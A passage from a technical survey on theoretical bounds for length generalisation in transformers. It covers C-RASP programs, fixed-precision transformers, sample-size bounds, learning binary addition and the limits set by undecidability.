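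The result applies to transformers with two or more layers that round their values to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP programs. It doesn't contradict the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, because that bound is for programs that cannot use constants in comparisons such as "at most four more a's than b's". Yang and colleagues proved that this restriction makes the programs weaker.

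### Bounds for fixed precision

If a transformer also rounds its values inside attention, it can count only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues proved that such transformers have a computable length bound that is exponential in their size, and that no better bound is possible in the worst case. For example, the rule "at least a billion a's" needs only 30 binary digits for its constant, but it gives the same answers as "reject everything" on all texts with fewer than a billion letters.

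The bound is of little use for addition because these transformers cannot check sums of unlimited length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, describe a fixed-precision transformer without positional encoding as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. A sum checker has to return to earlier states because the right verdict can keep changing. In the text 110, 001, 110, 001 and so on, for example, the sum is correct after each 001 but incomplete after each 110. An automaton that cannot return eventually runs out of new states, and its verdict then stays the same.

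| Class of rules | Sufficient training length | Can check binary sums of any length? |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with n states | 2n − 2 | Yes, if n is at least 3 |
| One-layer C-RASP as defined by Chen and colleagues | Order of T² | No |
| Transformers with fixed precision throughout | Exponential in their size | No |
| C-RASP of depth two | No computable bound | Yes |

The one-layer programs fail because they ignore column order. The columns 110, 001 form a correct sum, but swapping them makes it incorrect without changing the number of 1s. Automata have a usable formula and can check sums, but transformer training does not search through small automata.

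Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, had earlier found bounds for approximate agreement between idealised transformers with one or two layers, of the kind that Huang and colleagues use in their proof. For any long text, they construct a short one on which two such transformers behave almost as they do on the long one, for example because the relevant tokens occur in nearly the same proportions. Two transformers that agree on all short texts up to a small error must therefore nearly agree on long ones.

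For one layer at p bits of precision, the sufficient length is of the order of the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷s⁶τ²/ε².

Here γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the positional encoding repeats, s is the number of different symbols, τ is how far back attention can depend on position, and ε is the permitted error. With eight symbols, an error of 0.1, and L, Δ and τ all equal to 1, the second expression is 26 million, not counting a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The result for two layers assumes infinite precision. It is compatible with the impossibility proof because C-RASP comparisons seem to require abrupt jumps from one output to another, which these transformers cannot make.

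### How many examples, and how long

An exponential training length requires an even larger training set, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduced this number for fixed-precision transformers and for C-RASP programs of depth one. They proved that if two such rules differ, they differ on some text with a short compressed form, which gives each repeated part once with its number of repetitions. For instance, a billion a's compress to the letter a and a 30-digit binary number. The length of the compressed text is polynomial in the size of the rules, so exponentially many examples are enough, whereas the earlier bound was doubly exponential. Some of those examples may still be exponentially long when written out.

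They used this result to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. No C-RASP program can decide whether an arbitrary text has an even number of a's, but one can if the text contains at most k a's. The theory of Huang and colleagues therefore predicts length generalisation for every k, yet transformers failed at k = 50. The program for this task grows with k, and the new bound allows the number of examples needed to grow exponentially with k. To check only whether there are more than k a's, the program needs to store k in binary, and a polynomial number of examples is enough. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on that task. The explanation is plausible but not established, because an upper bound on the number of examples doesn't prove that fewer would fail.

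For sums with a fixed maximum number of columns, a similar conversion turns the C-RASP checker into a fixed-precision one of moderate size. The bound then applies, but it is exponential in some power of the number of columns. There are only 8ⁿ texts with n columns, so testing all of them would be no worse.

Henry and colleagues asked whether it is better to train on more texts or on longer ones. They proved that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on all texts up to a certain length C, they agree on all texts. C depends on the transformers' sizes and is at least the length of the longest path through an automaton that compares the two. With random texts, training below C gives no guarantee. At exactly C, few texts follow the whole path, so the required number of examples is multiplied by sᶜ, where s is the number of symbols. If s = 2 and C = 20, this factor is about a million. At three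 times that length, nearly every random text is informative, and the factor in their formula falls to about 1.

These guarantees limit the share of errors on random texts of any greater length, so rare failures can remain. The study considers two idealised learners. One picks any network that fits the data. The other draws random weights until it finds a network that fits, which favours solutions that many settings of the weights produce. Neither is how people train transformers.

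### Theorems about training itself

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved a result about gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step. Their networks have two layers, with every unit of one connected to every unit of the next, and are not transformers. The theorem concerns the limit in which the hidden layer is infinitely wide.

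In that limit, the output of a trained network follows a known probability distribution. Its average is a combination of the training answers, weighted by how similar the new input is to each training input. The researchers use this result to train on local rules instead of whole sums. The input has separate blocks for pairs of operand bits and for carries, and each training example fills one block. For 2 + 3, or 10 + 11 in binary, one block turns the low bits 0 and 1 into 1, and another turns the high bits 1 and 1 into 0 and a carry, which gives 101. An outside loop applies the network repeatedly, rounding the outputs to bits each time, until every carry has moved as far as it can, which takes at most two passes per bit.

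Training a network to add two ten-bit numbers requires 40 examples, although there are over a million possible pairs. Each network deviates randomly from the average because its starting weights are random. The researchers therefore average the outputs of many networks and prove that a large enough group executes every step correctly with high probability.

Unlike the length bounds, this theorem gives a guarantee about a learning method. But the training examples already contain the rules for adding bits and moving carries, and a special encoding makes them independent so that they don't interfere with each other. Each bit position has its own examples, so a network trained for ten bits cannot add eleven-bit numbers. The theorem also assumes gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, a squared-error loss, and an infinitely wide network, whereas real networks have finite width.

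In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) aimed for correctness at every length but tested it only by experiment. Their controller was an early version of the ones they later trained on 250 decimal sums. It stores its state as a list of numbers, which it multiplies at each step by a matrix that depends on the symbol it reads. Because this update is linear, training can process many steps in parallel.

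The training set had 20 sums for binary addition and 225 for decimal addition. The decimal sums were all 100 pairs of single digits, 100 pairs in which each number repeats one digit three times, such as 777 + 444, and 25 others. The best controllers made no errors up to 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits, where the researchers ran out of memory. The researchers matched the number of values in the state to the number of states in the program that produced the examples, so part of the solution was supplied in advance.

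At each length, they tested ten random pairs and every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, which they had found especially hard. A model that gets 26% of random pairs wrong could still answer all ten correctly. The length of each calculation is stronger evidence, since the longest binary sums took about 30 million steps.

### What undecidability leaves open

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every network in a class, but it is still possible to prove that a particular network is correct. The recursive addition program and the C-RASP checker for binary sums are two examples. The checker has depth two, so it belongs to a class with no computable length bound, but a short induction proves it correct.

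Training may still succeed despite the undecidability result. The proof concerns the pairs of rules of a given size that are hardest to tell apart, and addition may be much easier to distinguish from other rules than the programs that encode Diophantine equations are. For each program size, some finite training length is enough, and a researcher may be able to calculate it for a smaller class that contains addition, as with the three-state automata. However, a short bound for an ideal learner does not ensure that ordinary training will find the right rule.

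The impossibility results also depend on inputs of unlimited length. A deployed model has a maximum context and computes with a fixed number of bits, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, one could run it on all of them to decide whether it ever adds incorrectly, but even with only 12 symbols and a context of 100 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁸ inputs, which is too many to test.

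Some questions are also decidable for inputs of any length but can be impractical to answer. Yang and colleagues cite a result about transformers in which each attention head selects exactly one position. An algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text, but in the worst case it needs memory exponential in the transformer's size.
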